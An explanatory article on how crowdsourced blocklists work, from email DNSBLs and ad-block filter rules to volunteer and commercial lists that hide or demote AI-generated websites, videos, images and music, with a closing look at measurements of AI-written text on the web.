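# Crowdsourced blocklists and filters as decentralized oversight of machine-generated content

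## What is a crowdsourced blocklist, and how does it decide what people see?

A blocklist is a published list of sources or patterns that software uses to block, hide, demote or label content. A crowdsourced blocklist is built from the reports of many people, such as mail users who forward their spam, readers who flag junk websites, and volunteers who report advertisements that the filter missed. Other people subscribe to the list, and their mail servers or browsers apply it automatically, so one person's report can spare thousands of others the same spam. Since 2023, volunteers have applied the same method to AI-generated websites, video channels and images.

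The method comes from email. In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network) that had sent them spam or done other things they objected to. They first sent it out as a feed for routers, which then dropped all traffic from those addresses. Many network managers only wanted to refuse the mail, so the two put the list into the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names into addresses, according to Levine's *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010). That version soon became more popular, and others imitated it. Lewis and Sergeant's *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (2012) puts the number of public lists of this kind at more than 700. In the 2000s volunteers began writing similar lists to block advertising, for browser extensions such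 as Adblock and later Adblock Plus. Search blocklists came later. uBlacklist, an extension that removes chosen sites from Google's results, dates from June 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### From a report to a screen

A listing usually starts with a complaint. SpamCop, a long-running email blocklist, takes automatic submissions, and the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin has a plugin for sending them, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *DNS Blocklists*. Reporters choose what to complain about but have little power beyond that. Many maintainers also collect evidence without human reporters by running spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, so any mail they receive is probably spam.

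The maintainer, the person or group that decides what enters and leaves the list, has far more discretion. Maintainers decide how much evidence a listing needs, whether to list one address or the whole range around it, and when to remove an entry. Lewis and Sergeant deliberately decline to judge anyone's criteria, and hold that maintainers may list whatever they like, provided they publish their criteria and follow them. They find nothing inherently wrong even with "spite listings", entries for people who have insulted the maintainer, as long as the maintainer discloses the practice.

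The number of people behind a list varies widely. A search blocklist can be one person's text file, while Spamhaus is an organisation that has compiled email blocklists for over 25 years. Its partner company, Spamhaus Technology, reports assessing 3 million domains and analysing 7.5 billion mail connections a day, using hundreds of heuristics. Spamhaus draws up the criteria in consultation with senders and receivers of mail. At that scale, individual complaints are presumably a small part of the evidence.

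The published list involves no further judgment, but its format determines how quickly corrections reach subscribers. Levine advises maintainers to match the refresh time to how often the list changes. A list of addresses caught sending spam might change every few minutes, while subscribers can keep a copy of a list that changes slowly for days. Ad-block lists include a line that sets the update interval, for example five days, so a site that a maintainer clears on Monday may stay blocked in some browsers until the weekend.

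The subscriber then picks the lists and decides what should happen on a match. In email, the subscriber is normally a mail operator acting for everyone who has a mailbox there. In ad blocking and search, it is usually the reader. Finally, the enforcing software compares each message, request or search result with the list and acts on any match. The software makes no judgment at that point, because its programmers have already decided which actions are possible and what a list may do. For example, Adblock Plus has a type of rule that inspects the headers of a website's response. Adblock Plus' *How to write filters* explains that, because such rules carry a security risk, the company accepts them only from a user's own filters and from one list that it reviews itself.

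### Looking up a spam source

A DNSBL is a blocklist of mail-sending addresses that mail servers query through the DNS. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server to deliver a message, and the server's operator subscribes to a DNSBL at `bad.example.com`. (The addresses are Levine's own, from ranges that nobody uses for real machines.) The server then does the following:

1. It reverses the four numbers of the address, which gives `99.2.0.192`.
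2. It appends the list's domain, or zone, which gives `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`.
3. It looks this name up in the DNS, just as a browser looks up the name of a website.
4. If no record comes back, the address is not on the list. If an answer such as `127.0.0.2` comes back, it is.

The answer looks like an IP address but is only a code. Addresses that begin with 127 point a machine back to itself, so a program that treated the code as a real destination would send no traffic across the internet. The numbers are reversed in the first step because IP addresses run from general to specific, while DNS names run from specific to general. The reversal lets a maintainer cover all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2 with a single wildcard entry, `*.2.0.192.bad.example.com`.

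The code can also indicate why an address is listed. A maintainer might assign 2 to badly secured mail relays and 4 to machines with malware, and return `127.0.0.6` for an address that is both. Levine notes that most mail servers ignore this information and treat any answer as a listing. A separate text record can hold a written explanation, which the server often copies into its rejection notice, where a blocked sender can find out which list to complain to.

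Mail servers typically check several lists on every connection. In a common setup, the server goes through the lists in order and stops at the first match. It rejects the connection if the match is on a blocklist and accepts it if the match is on an allowlist (a list of trusted senders). If an address is on both a blocklist and an allowlist, whether its mail gets through depends on which list the operator put first.

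Because subscribers rely on a yes-or-no answer from somebody else's server, Levine's specification includes a safety check. Every list of this type must contain the test address 127.0.0.2 and must never contain 127.0.0.1. A subscriber's software can query both from time to time. If the first is missing, the list has stopped working, and if the second is present, the list is probably matching everything. A few DNSBLs hold domain names instead of numbers and work the same way without the reversal, which makes them more like today's lists of websites.

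### Rules for advertisements

An ad blocker works from a filter list, a text file of rules that tells it which requests to stop and which page elements to hide. A web page arrives in pieces, with the browser sending separate requests for images, scripts and so on, and the basic rule stops some of those requests before anything loads. Three short rules, in the syntax that Adblock Plus documents, show how the main types fit together:

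- `||example.com/ads/` is a blocking rule. The browser will not fetch anything from the site's ads directory. The two bars tie the pattern to the start of the domain name, so it also covers `www.example.com` but leaves `badexample.com` alone.
- `example.com##.ad-banner` is a hiding rule. Some advertisements sit in the page's own code, with no separate request to stop. This rule applies on example.com and hides any element that the site's designers gave the class name "ad-banner".
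- `@@||example.com/ads/banner.gif` is an exception rule. It lets this one file through although the first rule matches it.

An exception overrides every blocking rule that matches the same request, so whoever writes the exceptions has the last word on those requests.

Short patterns match more than their author intends. The filter `adv` blocks advertisements but also a page called `advice.html`. The author can fix this by narrowing the rule or adding the exception `@@advice`. Hiding rules can also be too broad. Without a domain in front, `##.sponsor` applies to every site the reader visits, including sites where the "sponsor" element is content the reader wants. A hiding rule that names a domain applies to the whole domain, because the syntax can't limit the rule to one section of a site.

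### Patterns for search results

A search blocklist is a list of domains that a browser extension or search engine removes from results or ranks lower. In the notation of uBlacklist's *Advanced Features*, the pattern `*://*.example.com/*` covers every page on example.com and its subdomains. When a Google result matches, the uBlacklist extension removes it from the results page. Readers can still reach the site by typing its address or following a link from elsewhere.

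Patterns can be much narrower than a whole domain. For example, `*://example.org/hoge/*` covers a single directory, and other expressions match words in a result's title or apply only to image search. On mixed domains, which carry both human-written and AI-generated material, a maintainer who knows which part is AI-generated can list only that part if the site keeps it in a separate place. Often the site doesn't, and the maintainer has to list the whole domain or none of it.

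Readers can overrule a list they subscribe to. Adding a line that begins with `@`, such as `@*://example.com/*`, restores a site that the list removes, and starting the line with `@1` instead highlights the site in blue. Starting a list is about as easy. The maintainer puts a text file on a web server (the extension's documentation suggests GitHub, a code-hosting site) and, without anyone vetting the file, shares a link that opens the extension with the subscription already filled in.

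### What a match sets off, and what a mistake costs

Blocklists make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate source or item that a maintainer lists or software blocks by mistake. A false negative is an unwanted one that the list misses. Neither error rate means much alone. If a list is tested on 1,000 messages, 800 of them spam, and matches 720 of the spam messages and one of the 200 legitimate ones, it catches 90 per cent of the spam with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. A list that matched every message would catch all the spam, but it would also catch all the legitimate mail. Apache SpamAssassin uses this example to warn administrators against comparisons that leave out false positives.

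Maintainers list sources rather than the individual items readers care about. A mail server infected with malware sends both spam and its owner's ordinary letters. Lewis and Sergeant call such entries "mixed", and point out that some maintainers also list whole ranges of addresses because of a few bad ones. A listing can therefore be correct by the maintainer's criteria and still block a message that somebody wanted. Some listings don't imply wrongdoing at all. For example, Spamhaus lists legitimate addresses that should not be sending email, such as those of household devices.

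How much a false positive hurts depends on what the subscriber's software does with the match. There are five main possibilities.

| Action | What the software does on a match | What a false positive costs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Refuses the message, or stops the request before anything loads | The item never arrives |
| Hiding | Keeps the item off the screen | The reader has to reach it some other way |
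| Demotion | Ranks the item lower without removing it | Fewer people find it |
| Labelling | Shows the item with a mark or warning | The item arrives under suspicion |
| Adding to a score | Counts the listing together with other signs | Often nothing, unless other signs point the same way |

Scoring is the most forgiving of these. In SpamAssassin, each test that a message fails adds points, and by default the filter treats a total of 5 or more as spam. If a listing on some DNSBL adds 3 points, a message from a listed address with nothing else wrong goes through. If the message also has suspicious wording that adds 2.5 points, it scores 5.5 and the filter marks it. Under these weights, one maintainer's error can't get an otherwise clean message marked as spam, but a correct listing alone won't stop a carefully written spam message either. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf* calls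 the default of 5 "quite aggressive" and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider. It advises against deleting marked mail automatically, and tells operators who insist on it to delete only at 15 or above. The filter can instead put a tag such as "SPAM" in the subject line and let the recipient decide.

The effect of demotion is harder to judge than that of removal. Kagi, a subscription search engine that also collects user reports of AI-generated junk under the name SlopStop, lets users lower a domain in their own results. A wrongly demoted page on an obscure subject may stay near the top because it has little competition. On a popular subject, demotion can push a page so far down that hardly anyone scrolls to it, which is nearly the same as removing it.

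The table doesn't show whether the people affected find out. In email, blocking can be the most visible action, even though it also looks like the harshest. *How blocklists work…*, a Spamhaus explainer reposted by the mail host Very Good Email, recommends that receivers reject listed mail instead of silently discarding it, because the sender then learns that the message did not arrive. The sender can then telephone or dispute the listing. A message in a junk folder can be recovered, but the sender assumes it arrived and the recipient may never look there. Filtering is even harder to notice in search. A site's owner gets no notice when extensions drop it from results, and the searcher learns of it only if the software shows what it removed. A mild action that goes unnoticed can do more harm over time than a severe one that draws a quick complaint.

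### An opinion, not an order

It is tolerable for private volunteers to publish lists of other people's addresses because the lists do nothing by themselves. Lewis and Sergeant observe that a DNSBL without users blocks no mail. Its operator expresses an opinion about an address, and administrators who act on that opinion do so voluntarily and are responsible for the consequences. Spamhaus makes the same argument in the explainer that Very Good Email reposted. The receiver refuses the mail within its own network, under its own policy, and the sender remains free to write to everybody else.

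The principle also gives us a reason to expect maintainers to behave well. *Blocklists and standards* (2007), by the email delivery consultancy Word to the Wise, compares Spamhaus to a private security company that enforces the standards of the communities that hire it. The comparison is imperfect, as the consultancy admits, because Spamhaus writes its own standards. But mail operators endorse those standards when they sign up, and they will stop using a list if its maintainer adds entries too aggressively.

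This is a good argument where subscribers have really chosen the list, can see its mistakes and find it easy to leave. Default settings undermine the first condition. Spamhaus tells administrators in its *Frequently asked questions* to understand any DNSBL fully before deploying it. Yet SpamAssassin comes with lists from Mailspike, SpamCop, Spamhaus, SURBL and URIBL already switched on. An administrator who installs it and changes nothing has subscribed to all of them, quite possibly without reading their policies. In practice the choice has moved to the committee that runs the project, which publishes criteria for default lists. The project bars any list whose operators block heavy users by returning deliberately wrong answers, and it switched off an allowlist called DNSWL for doing so. This is responsible, and probably better informed than most administrators' own choices would be, but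 the lists' opinions now reach the mail server with the project's endorsement.

Adblock Plus says it likewise turns on three lists at installation: the general-purpose EasyList, a list against sites that try to get around ad blockers, and Acceptable Ads, which lets through ads that meet certain conditions. People who install it and never open its settings are therefore subscribed to a list that allows some ads.

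Users of large mail services have even less choice. In July 2018 Word to the Wise reported that Microsoft was rejecting mail based on a Spamhaus listing. People with Microsoft mailboxes had not chosen that list and would not normally learn which messages Microsoft had rejected because of it. Formally, Microsoft was acting on an opinion, but for a small business whose customers use Microsoft mailboxes, that differs little from an order to block its mail.

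Maintainers cannot stop subscribers from misapplying a list either. Spamhaus (2024) describes steady complaints from people whose own provider rejects their outgoing mail because their address is on a Spamhaus list. Two of these lists, the Policy Blocklist and the Exploits Blocklist, are meant for checking mail that arrives from outside, but some providers use them to check their own customers' outgoing mail instead. Spamhaus calls this misuse but cannot prevent it, because the providers control their own servers.

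Of the three systems, uBlacklist follows the principle most closely, because readers add each subscription by hand and can cancel any entry by adding one line of their own.

### Machine-generated, low-quality, deceptive

Before a blocklist can work, its maintainer has to decide what belongs on it. Spamhaus's standard for listing is "unsolicited bulk email," according to Word to the Wise. This standard depends on consent and quantity, so nobody has to judge whether a message is well written or true. Mail that reaches a spam trap is provably unsolicited, since nobody behind the trap can have asked for it.

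Lists of AI content have no such ready-made test, and complaints about that content tend to conflate three properties. "Machine-generated" describes an item's origin, "low-quality" describes its value to a reader, and "deceptive" means that it misleads people about its subject or about who made it. An automated local weather report is machine-generated but may be neither low-quality nor deceptive. People wrote worthless articles to catch search traffic long before language models could. A human's review of a product they never used is deceptive, though it may be well written. The common term "AI slop" means AI-generated content that is low-quality, deceptive, or both, and is made to win ranking or attention.

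The three also require different evidence. A reader can check a false claim against the facts, and can show that a named author does not exist. Quality is a matter of judgment, and reasonable subscribers will disagree about it. Origin is a matter of fact, but a finished page often carries no reliable trace of it, and there is no equivalent of the spam trap to settle the question.

The same entry can be right or wrong depending on what the maintainer said the list would contain. A careful, accurate site written by a language model belongs on a list of machine-generated sites but is a false positive on a list of slop. A human-written content farm does not belong on a list of machine-generated sites, even though many subscribers would be glad to see it blocked. Lewis and Sergeant hold that a maintainer must not add entries that fall outside the published criteria. In their example, if a maintainer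 says a list contains open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages for anyone, then a notorious spammer who runs no open relay has to stay off it.

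## Which community lists now target machine-generated content?

The volunteers who list AI websites differ considerably in what they include, from any site with AI-generated images to bad search results of any origin. Their lists are mostly text files on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue (a public discussion thread) or a pull request (a proposed edit that the maintainer can accept or refuse).

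### Domain lists kept by volunteers

The Huge AI Blocklist probably affects the most people, because the search engine DuckDuckGo draws on it. Its maintainer, who goes by laylavish, created the repository on 30 December 2023. By the following April it had 821 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), according to Ecosyste.ms. In *uBlockOrigin & uBlacklist Huge AI Blocklist*, laylavish describes it as a hand-picked collection of more than 1,000 sites that contain AI-generated content, meant to clean up image searches on Google, DuckDuckGo and Bing.

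A site qualifies for laylavish's list if it contains AI-generated content, but the maintainer gives no test for this. Taken literally, the criterion would cover a large part of the web. Sites that mix human and AI images, such as DeviantArt, ArtStation and stock photo libraries, therefore go into a separate, optional "nuclear" list. This seems sensible, because readers can decide whether removing the AI images on DeviantArt is worth losing the human artists' work too.

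An entry's effect depends on which version of the list a reader installs. In the ad blocker uBlock Origin, a rule removes any search result whose link contains a given text, such as `example.com`, but the site itself stays reachable. A rule for `example.com` also removes results for `badexample.com`. laylavish also publishes the list as a hosts file, which computers check for addresses before they query the DNS. An entry there makes the whole site unreachable, and on Pi-hole, which filters traffic for a home network, it does so for everyone on that network.

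The list also used to include keyword rules, but laylavish removed them because they ignore context and now offers them as optional extras. One hides results with "diffusion" in the link text, a reference to the image generator Stable Diffusion, so it would also hide a page about the diffusion of gases. Another matches the capital letters "AI" anywhere in the text, including inside "AIDS".

A smaller project by the GitHub user alvi-se covers only content farms, which publish many cheap articles for advertising and referral income. alvi-se calls it "a personal list" of sites found while browsing, in the description that rdmuser quotes in *uBlock Origin Filter List for Blocking AI-Generated Content Farms*. The repository had 581 stars by April 2026. SourcePulse's summary of it, *ai-ublock-blacklist*, lists the signs that alvi-se looks for, including generic introductions, missing sources, excessive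 referral links and prose that reads like AI output. Human-written content farms show all of these signs except the prose style, so the signs are better evidence that a site is a content farm than that an AI wrote it. alvi-se treats them as guidelines, and the list leans towards Italian websites because of where alvi-se lives.

Few people contribute. SourcePulse counted six issues and one pull request in 30 days. Contributors can list a single path instead of a whole domain, which helps with sites that mix human-written and AI-generated articles, but they don't always do this. A participant in the forum thread *uBlock Origin filter list to block AI generated content and websites* pointed out that a contributor to one such list had proposed blocking an entire domain over one author who published both kinds there.

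A typical entry in alvi-se's list is `||example.com^$doc`. The `$doc` option applies the rule to the page itself, so uBlock Origin shows a warning when the reader tries to open it and lets them continue if they choose. The site still appears in search results. The warning is more annoying than a silently hidden result, but the reader can tell that the site was blocked.

BadWebsiteBlocklist, by a maintainer called popcar, mostly avoids the question of origin. popcar, in *Making a Blocklist to Remove Spam from Search Engines*, gives four grounds for listing:

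- AI spam, or very low-effort spam written to rank in search engines
- advertising that poses as information, such as a VPN company's ranking of VPNs with its own product at the top
- sites that trick people into installing unwanted software
- sites that republish articles from elsewhere

Human-written content farms also qualify for popcar's blocklist. The list includes MSN, Microsoft's news portal, because popcar argues that its copies often outrank the original articles. Some people objected, but popcar kept the entry. popcar admits that a fair bit of the list can be biased, but thinks a maintainer who insisted on complete objectivity would block nothing.

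popcar's blocklist had just over 250 lines when popcar wrote about it. Each entry has its own GitHub issue explaining why it was added, usually with links to the offending pages, and anyone can open an issue to ask popcar to unblock a site. popcar complains that most blocklists have thousands of lines with no explanation, and admits to forgetting the reasons for personal blocks within a week. The list is also narrower than laylavish's, which according to popcar removes popular forums such as Reddit's r/machinelearning. If a company has a real product and a spammy blog, popcar tries to list only the blog's subdomain.

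Explaining every entry takes time, so this method could hardly cover all the spam on the web, and popcar targets only the sites that reach the first few pages of results. After adding about 100 entries, popcar began to notice better results on DuckDuckGo. This is the impression of one person who had reason to hope the list was working, but the strategy is plausible because most people never look at lower-ranked spam.

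### A search engine adopts a volunteer list

Installing any of these lists requires a browser extension. DuckDuckGo removed that requirement for its image search on 14 July 2025, when it announced a menu for hiding AI-generated images, as Engadget reported in *DuckDuckGo now allows you to filter out AI images in search results* (2025). The company said that the filter relied on hand-curated, open-source blocklists, including the Huge AI Blocklist's "nuclear" list, in a statement that Tom's Guide quoted in *DuckDuckGo becomes first browser to add AI image filter*.

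DuckDuckGo still credits the Huge AI Blocklist in its help pages and warns that the lists it uses are not exhaustive. People can apply the filter to a single search, turn it on permanently in their settings, or start from noai.duckduckgo.com, which also leaves out the search engine's AI answers and chat prompts.

DuckDuckGo's filter greatly extended the reach of the work by laylavish and the other contributors, because people who have never heard of GitHub can now apply it with one click. But the filter also combines two decisions that laylavish had kept separate. DuckDuckGo only lets users show or hide AI images, and its filter includes the list for mixed sites. If DuckDuckGo applies that list by domain, as laylavish wrote it, then people who hide AI images also lose human drawings on DeviantArt and real photographs from stock libraries, which the menu's name gives them no reason to expect.

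Users also lose some control. A uBlacklist subscriber can restore a site by adding one line, while DuckDuckGo's help page describes no way to exempt a single site. An illustrator whose portfolio is hidden would have to persuade DuckDuckGo or the list's volunteers to restore it. DuckDuckGo names its source, so the illustrator can find out whom to ask.

### How Kagi handles a report

SlopStop, which Kagi released in November 2025, lets any user report a search result, but only Kagi decides how to act on the report. *Implement a global blocklist for AI content farm*, an earlier post by a user on the company's feedback forum, had asked for something closer to the GitHub model, with a switch in Kagi's settings and a public list that would accept well-founded edits from anyone. The user's example was TUAW, a defunct blog about Apple that had come back as an AI content farm, with rewritten versions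 of its old articles under the names of its former writers.

Kagi's *SlopStop*, the feature's documentation, sets out the procedure for web pages:

1. A user clicks the shield icon next to a search result and reports it. The report then appears in the user's settings as "Under review".
2. Kagi reviews the report individually and compares it with its own signals. Several reports about one domain can speed up the review. Kagi typically finishes within a week.
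3. The reviewers decide whether the reported page is AI-generated.
4. If it is, they consider the domain. If the domain is mixed, Kagi flags the page as AI-generated but does not demote it.
5. If AI generated most of the domain, "typically more than 80%" of its pages, Kagi flags the whole domain as AI slop and demotes it in web results.
6. Any user who thinks this is wrong can report the result as "not AI slop". Kagi then reviews it again and, if it agrees, removes the flag and adjusts the ranking.

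Kagi judges subdomains separately, which can change the outcome. Suppose a site has a shop with 300 pages at `shop.example.com`, 15 of them AI-generated, and a blog with 200 pages at `blog.example.com`, 190 of them AI-generated. If Kagi judged the whole site together, the AI share would be 41 per cent (205 of 500 pages) and it would demote nothing. Because it judges them separately, it would demote the blog, at 95 per cent, and leave the shop alone, at 5 per cent, much as popcar does by hand.

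The 80 per cent threshold protects sites that use AI for some of their pages, but if AI wrote 85 per cent of a domain, the human-written 15 per cent moves down as well. Kagi does not explain in its documentation how it estimates the share, and on a site with thousands of pages the estimate could depend heavily on which ones the reviewers check. The word "typically" also leaves them room to depart from the threshold.

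Kagi is stricter with images and videos. By default, it marks and demotes even a single AI-generated image, wherever it appears, and then crawls the host domain to see whether it mostly carries such images. It treats videos the same way, but checks the channel instead and demotes it if most of its content is AI-generated. An AI-written article on a good blog therefore keeps its ranking in web search, while an AI-generated illustration on the same blog ranks lower in image search. This makes some sense, because people searching for images want the picture itself and the quality of the site matters less. Users can also have Kagi hide AI-generated images and videos it classes as slop, but that setting is off by default.

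Kagi's review procedure does not quite match its definition of slop. *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) defines slop by its deceptiveness or low value, but the documented test for a domain is how much of its content AI generated, with no separate test for deception or value. Kagi instead assumes that a domain is slop if its only business is publishing AI content. That assumption is probably right for nearly all content farms, but under it, an accurate, fully automated weather site would also count as slop.

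Kagi also wants to use the reports to build the largest dataset of AI-slop domains on the web and develop its own detection technology from it. It describes the crowdsourced effort as a start towards a "final, automated solution", so the people who file reports are also producing training data for software that may replace them. Kagi promised to share access to the database "soon", and the announcement still contained that promise in June 2026. It does not appear to have released the dataset since, nor any count of reports, demotions or successful challenges. Without that data, outsiders cannot tell how well SlopStop works, even though they know its rules in some detail.

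### Channels and videos on YouTube

Domain lists can't separate AI-generated videos from other videos on YouTube, because they all share one domain. Several browser extensions list channels instead. The largest of these, *AiBlock for YouTube*, had 9,000 users on Chrome in June 2026. It downloads a community blocklist when it first runs, although users can turn that off.

A user proposes a channel by clicking a flag button in the video player or right-clicking on a video. The extension sends the channel's handle, along with the address of a video as evidence, under a username or anonymously. The submission needs approval before it enters the shared list, but the submitter can choose to block the channel in their own browser in the meantime. The project can ban submitters or limit how many submissions they send.

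The project also has a "warnlist" of channels that stay visible but get a warning overlay, according to the extension's earlier listing, *AI Channel Blocker for YouTube*. This gives the project a milder option when it is less sure about a channel, or when AI made only some of the channel's videos. Users can also keep their own blocklists, warnlists and whitelists. The extension can show a banner when YouTube itself has marked a video as AI-made.

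Channel lists depend on matching channel names correctly. Early versions of AiBlock cut off channel handles at the first character outside the basic Latin alphabet. Anyone who reported a channel with a Polish name might submit only a fragment of it, and the extension failed to recognise such channels even when they were on the list.

Other extensions use different units and criteria. Mikeboothdesign's *Slop Block* describes a shared database of individual videos, modelled on SponsorBlock, an extension whose users mark sponsored segments so that others can skip them. Nikoboi's *YouTube DeSlop* lists channels whose content is fully AI-generated, as well as channels that promote such content or teach people how to make it. A teacher who records lessons about AI video tools therefore meets the criteria for Nikoboi's list, even if nothing on the channel is machine-generated.

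Listing single videos is more precise than listing channels, and it avoids blocking a whole channel over one experiment. But it needs many more reports, because each new upload must be reported separately. SponsorBlock has the same problem, but it also has a large community to deal with it. Slop Block had only 16 users in July 2026, so the chance that one of them has already reported the video you are about to watch is close to zero. YouTube DeSlop had 82 users, and Dead Internet's *AI Block for YouTube*, which offers Firefox users another crowdsourced channel list, had seven. Each has its own list, so a report to one does not automatically help subscribers to another. Mikeboothdesign hopes eventually to open the Slop Block database to developers of alternative YouTube apps. That might help Slop Block more than finding new users one at a time, much as DuckDuckGo helped the Huge AI Blocklist.

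### Labels on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky has built third-party lists into its design. Users can subscribe to independent moderation services, called labelers, which work on top of the company's own moderation, according to Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants*. Bluesky explains in its technical documentation that a label is an assertion about a particular post, account, list or feed. A labeler's labels affect only its subscribers, whose own settings determine whether the app hides the item, shows a warning or ignores the label.

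One of these services, the AI Imagery Labeler, marks AI-generated images. It had the second most likes, 9,161, in a list of labelers that Ecosyste.ms copied in May 2025. Likes are a poor measure of subscriber numbers, but they suggest that it has a much larger following than most of the YouTube extensions.

Human moderators make the labelling decisions, and the AI Imagery Labeler team has ruled out detection software for now, according to the project's handbook. The moderators learn the typical characteristics of AI images and remain anonymous. When the team explains a decision, it refers to "Moderator 1" or "Moderator 2". Anonymity protects moderators who may face angry artists, but it also makes it harder for the person labelled to know whether the moderator had any relevant skill.

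The handbook compares the label to one for nudity, which describes what an image contains without approving or condemning it. Moderators therefore only have to judge an image's origin, not its quality. Origin is still hard to define. The handbook covers any visual content that AI or machine learning "created or modified", which on a strict reading includes a photo that a phone has sharpened automatically. It then gives the target as images made by GANs, or generative adversarial networks, an older technique that most of today's popular image generators don't use. In practice, the moderators presumably look for what people commonly call AI art. The team explicitly excludes algorithmic art made without a neural network, such as patterns drawn from mathematical formulas.

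### Artists on music services

Lists of AI musicians developed largely around Spotify because the company long did not label such acts. Slime Dot, an R&B act with more than 100,000 monthly listeners, shows why people wanted these lists. In a May 2026 interview with GQ, Slime Dot denied being an AI artist, and the magazine presented the article as debunking the rumours. GQ later added a note conceding that Slime Dot was an AI avatar. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* reports that SoullessMusic, a public database of AI artists on Spotify, rates the act "almost certainly AI", based on an analysis of three tracks and the speed at which new ones appeared.

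Graeme Fulton, who runs SoullessMusic, takes submissions from users. He has built a detector from open-source models, and he also checks a track's metadata for traces of particular music generators and searches Wikipedia for the artist. He reviews each case manually before adding it. A similar site, SlopTracker, lets people paste in a link to a track and returns the probability that it is AI-generated. It rated one of Slime Dot's songs 95 per cent likely to come from the music generator Suno. Fulton told 404 Media that false positives will happen because it is still hard to tell what is AI. His manual review should catch some of the detector's mistakes, but he can't be certain which tracks are AI-generated either, and much of what he reviews is the detector's output.

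SoullessMusic only publishes its verdicts, but other projects act on theirs. Cedrik Sixtus, a software developer in Leipzig, wrote the Spotify AI Blocker, which labels and blocks more than 4,700 suspected AI artists. Hundreds of people have downloaded it, according to a BBC story that MyJoyOnline reprinted. To identify artists, Sixtus draws on existing community lists and looks for unusually frequent releases and AI-style cover art, using detection tools as a supplement. Borrowing from other lists saves work, but an artist may then appear on two lists because of one person's judgment, and if that judgment is wrong, the second list makes it look confirmed.

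CappyT's *Ammit* describes a more cautious extension for Spotify and YouTube Music. It skips tracks by artists on a curated list of confirmed AI artists. It scores all other artists using public information, such as the age of their catalogue, their release pattern, their audience size, and whether they have played concerts, sold merchandise or appeared in MusicBrainz, an open music database. A human musician who has just released a first album from home would look suspicious on several of these measures, so the extension sends suspected artists to a review list, where the listener decides, unless the listener has turned on automatic blocking. Listeners can also choose to send anonymous reports that an artist is or is not AI, which help maintain the shared list.

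In August 2026, Spotify announced its own "AI Persona" badges for AI profiles that pose as human artists, to appear from mid-September on profiles, in search results and in playlists (Michigan Public, *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, 2026). The company says the badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how they made the music. A real person who publishes AI-generated songs under their own name should get no badge, though a blocklist maintainer who cares about the music's origin would still list them. Spotify asks people who upload tracks to disclose whether they used AI to make them.

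### Similar names, different purposes

Many blocklists with "AI" in their names hide the AI features that companies have added to their websites, rather than detect AI-generated content. For example, hadesTTW promises that *AI Blocker* will block "all AI content on the internet", but the extension works only on a short list of services that includes Gmail, Google Docs and Reddit. It had 8,247 users on Firefox in July 2026. *Stevos GenAI Blocklist* mainly removes features such as GitHub's Copilot buttons and Google's AI summaries, although it also hides images on some art sites if the uploader has tagged them as AI-generated. These features are easy to identify because the company has usually put its own name on the button.

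Other lists keep AI companies' crawlers away from websites. Perishable Press publishes one for site owners who don't want AI developers to collect their pages as training data. The list doesn't filter what readers see.

The Huge AI Blocklist includes some rules that fall outside its stated purpose of cleaning up image search. In June 2025 laylavish accepted a contributor's rules for removing the "Try Gemini" buttons from Gmail, Google Drive and Google Docs. Few subscribers are likely to mind, but Lewis and Sergeant advised maintainers of email blocklists to keep such entries out.

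### The lists compared

The last column below covers ways to get an entry removed for everyone. Several of these tools also let users make exceptions that apply only to themselves.

| List or service | Unit listed | Who decides | Action taken | Way to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge AI Blocklist | Mostly domains | laylavish, with contributors | Removes search results; the hosts file blocks the site | Pull request on GitHub |
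| alvi-se's list | Domain or path | alvi-se, with contributors | Shows a warning in place of the page | GitHub issue or pull request, with no set procedure |
| BadWebsiteBlocklist | Subdomain or domain | popcar, with a public reason for each entry | Removes search results | Unblock request on GitHub |
| DuckDuckGo's image filter | Sites on public lists | The lists' maintainers; DuckDuckGo chooses the lists | Hides images for users who ask | No stated route at DuckDuckGo; the lists' maintainers |
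| SlopStop | Page, image, video, domain or channel | Kagi, after a user's report | Flags, and in most cases demotes | "Not AI slop" report |
| AiBlock for YouTube | Channel | The project, after a user's submission | Hides or warns | No stated procedure; contact through GitHub or Discord |
| Slop Block | Video | Users, through a shared database | Blocks the video | No stated procedure; support email |
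| AI Imagery Labeler | Images on Bluesky | Anonymous human moderators | Labels; subscribers choose the effect | Contact with the moderators |
| SoullessMusic | Artist | Graeme Fulton, with a detector | Publishes a verdict | No stated route |
| Spotify AI Blocker | Artist | Cedrik Sixtus, partly from other lists | Labels and blocks | No stated route |
| Ammit | Artist | CappyT's list, plus a score for unlisted artists | Skips tracks | "Not AI" report |

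## Can volunteers keep up with the volume?

The Huge AI Blocklist covers somewhat more than 1,000 sites, and popcar's list had about 250 lines when popcar described it. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how fast AI-generated sites appear and how long a person takes to check one.

### How much there is

The best recent measurement for text comes from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026). The researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026 and archived by the non-profit Common Crawl. They used Open Pangram, a downloadable AI detector, to score each page from 0 (fully human-written) to 1 (fully AI-generated). In July 2026, 10 per cent of the sampled pages scored 0.2 or more, the threshold the researchers used for their count.

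This figure understates how much new text is AI-written, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Of the pages in the July sample dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35 per cent showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date in their code, and these pages are not a random sample, so the true share for new pages could be quite different. But Pew Research Center notes that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35 per cent for newly published websites, using the Internet Archive and a different method.

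AI text is much more common on some kinds of site than on others:

| Domain | Pages with signs of AI authorship, early 2021 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Hardly anyone was publishing AI-written pages in early 2021, so the first column is probably almost all detector error. The 2026 figures for .edu and .gov are not much higher, so a volunteer looking for AI content farms can mostly ignore those domains.

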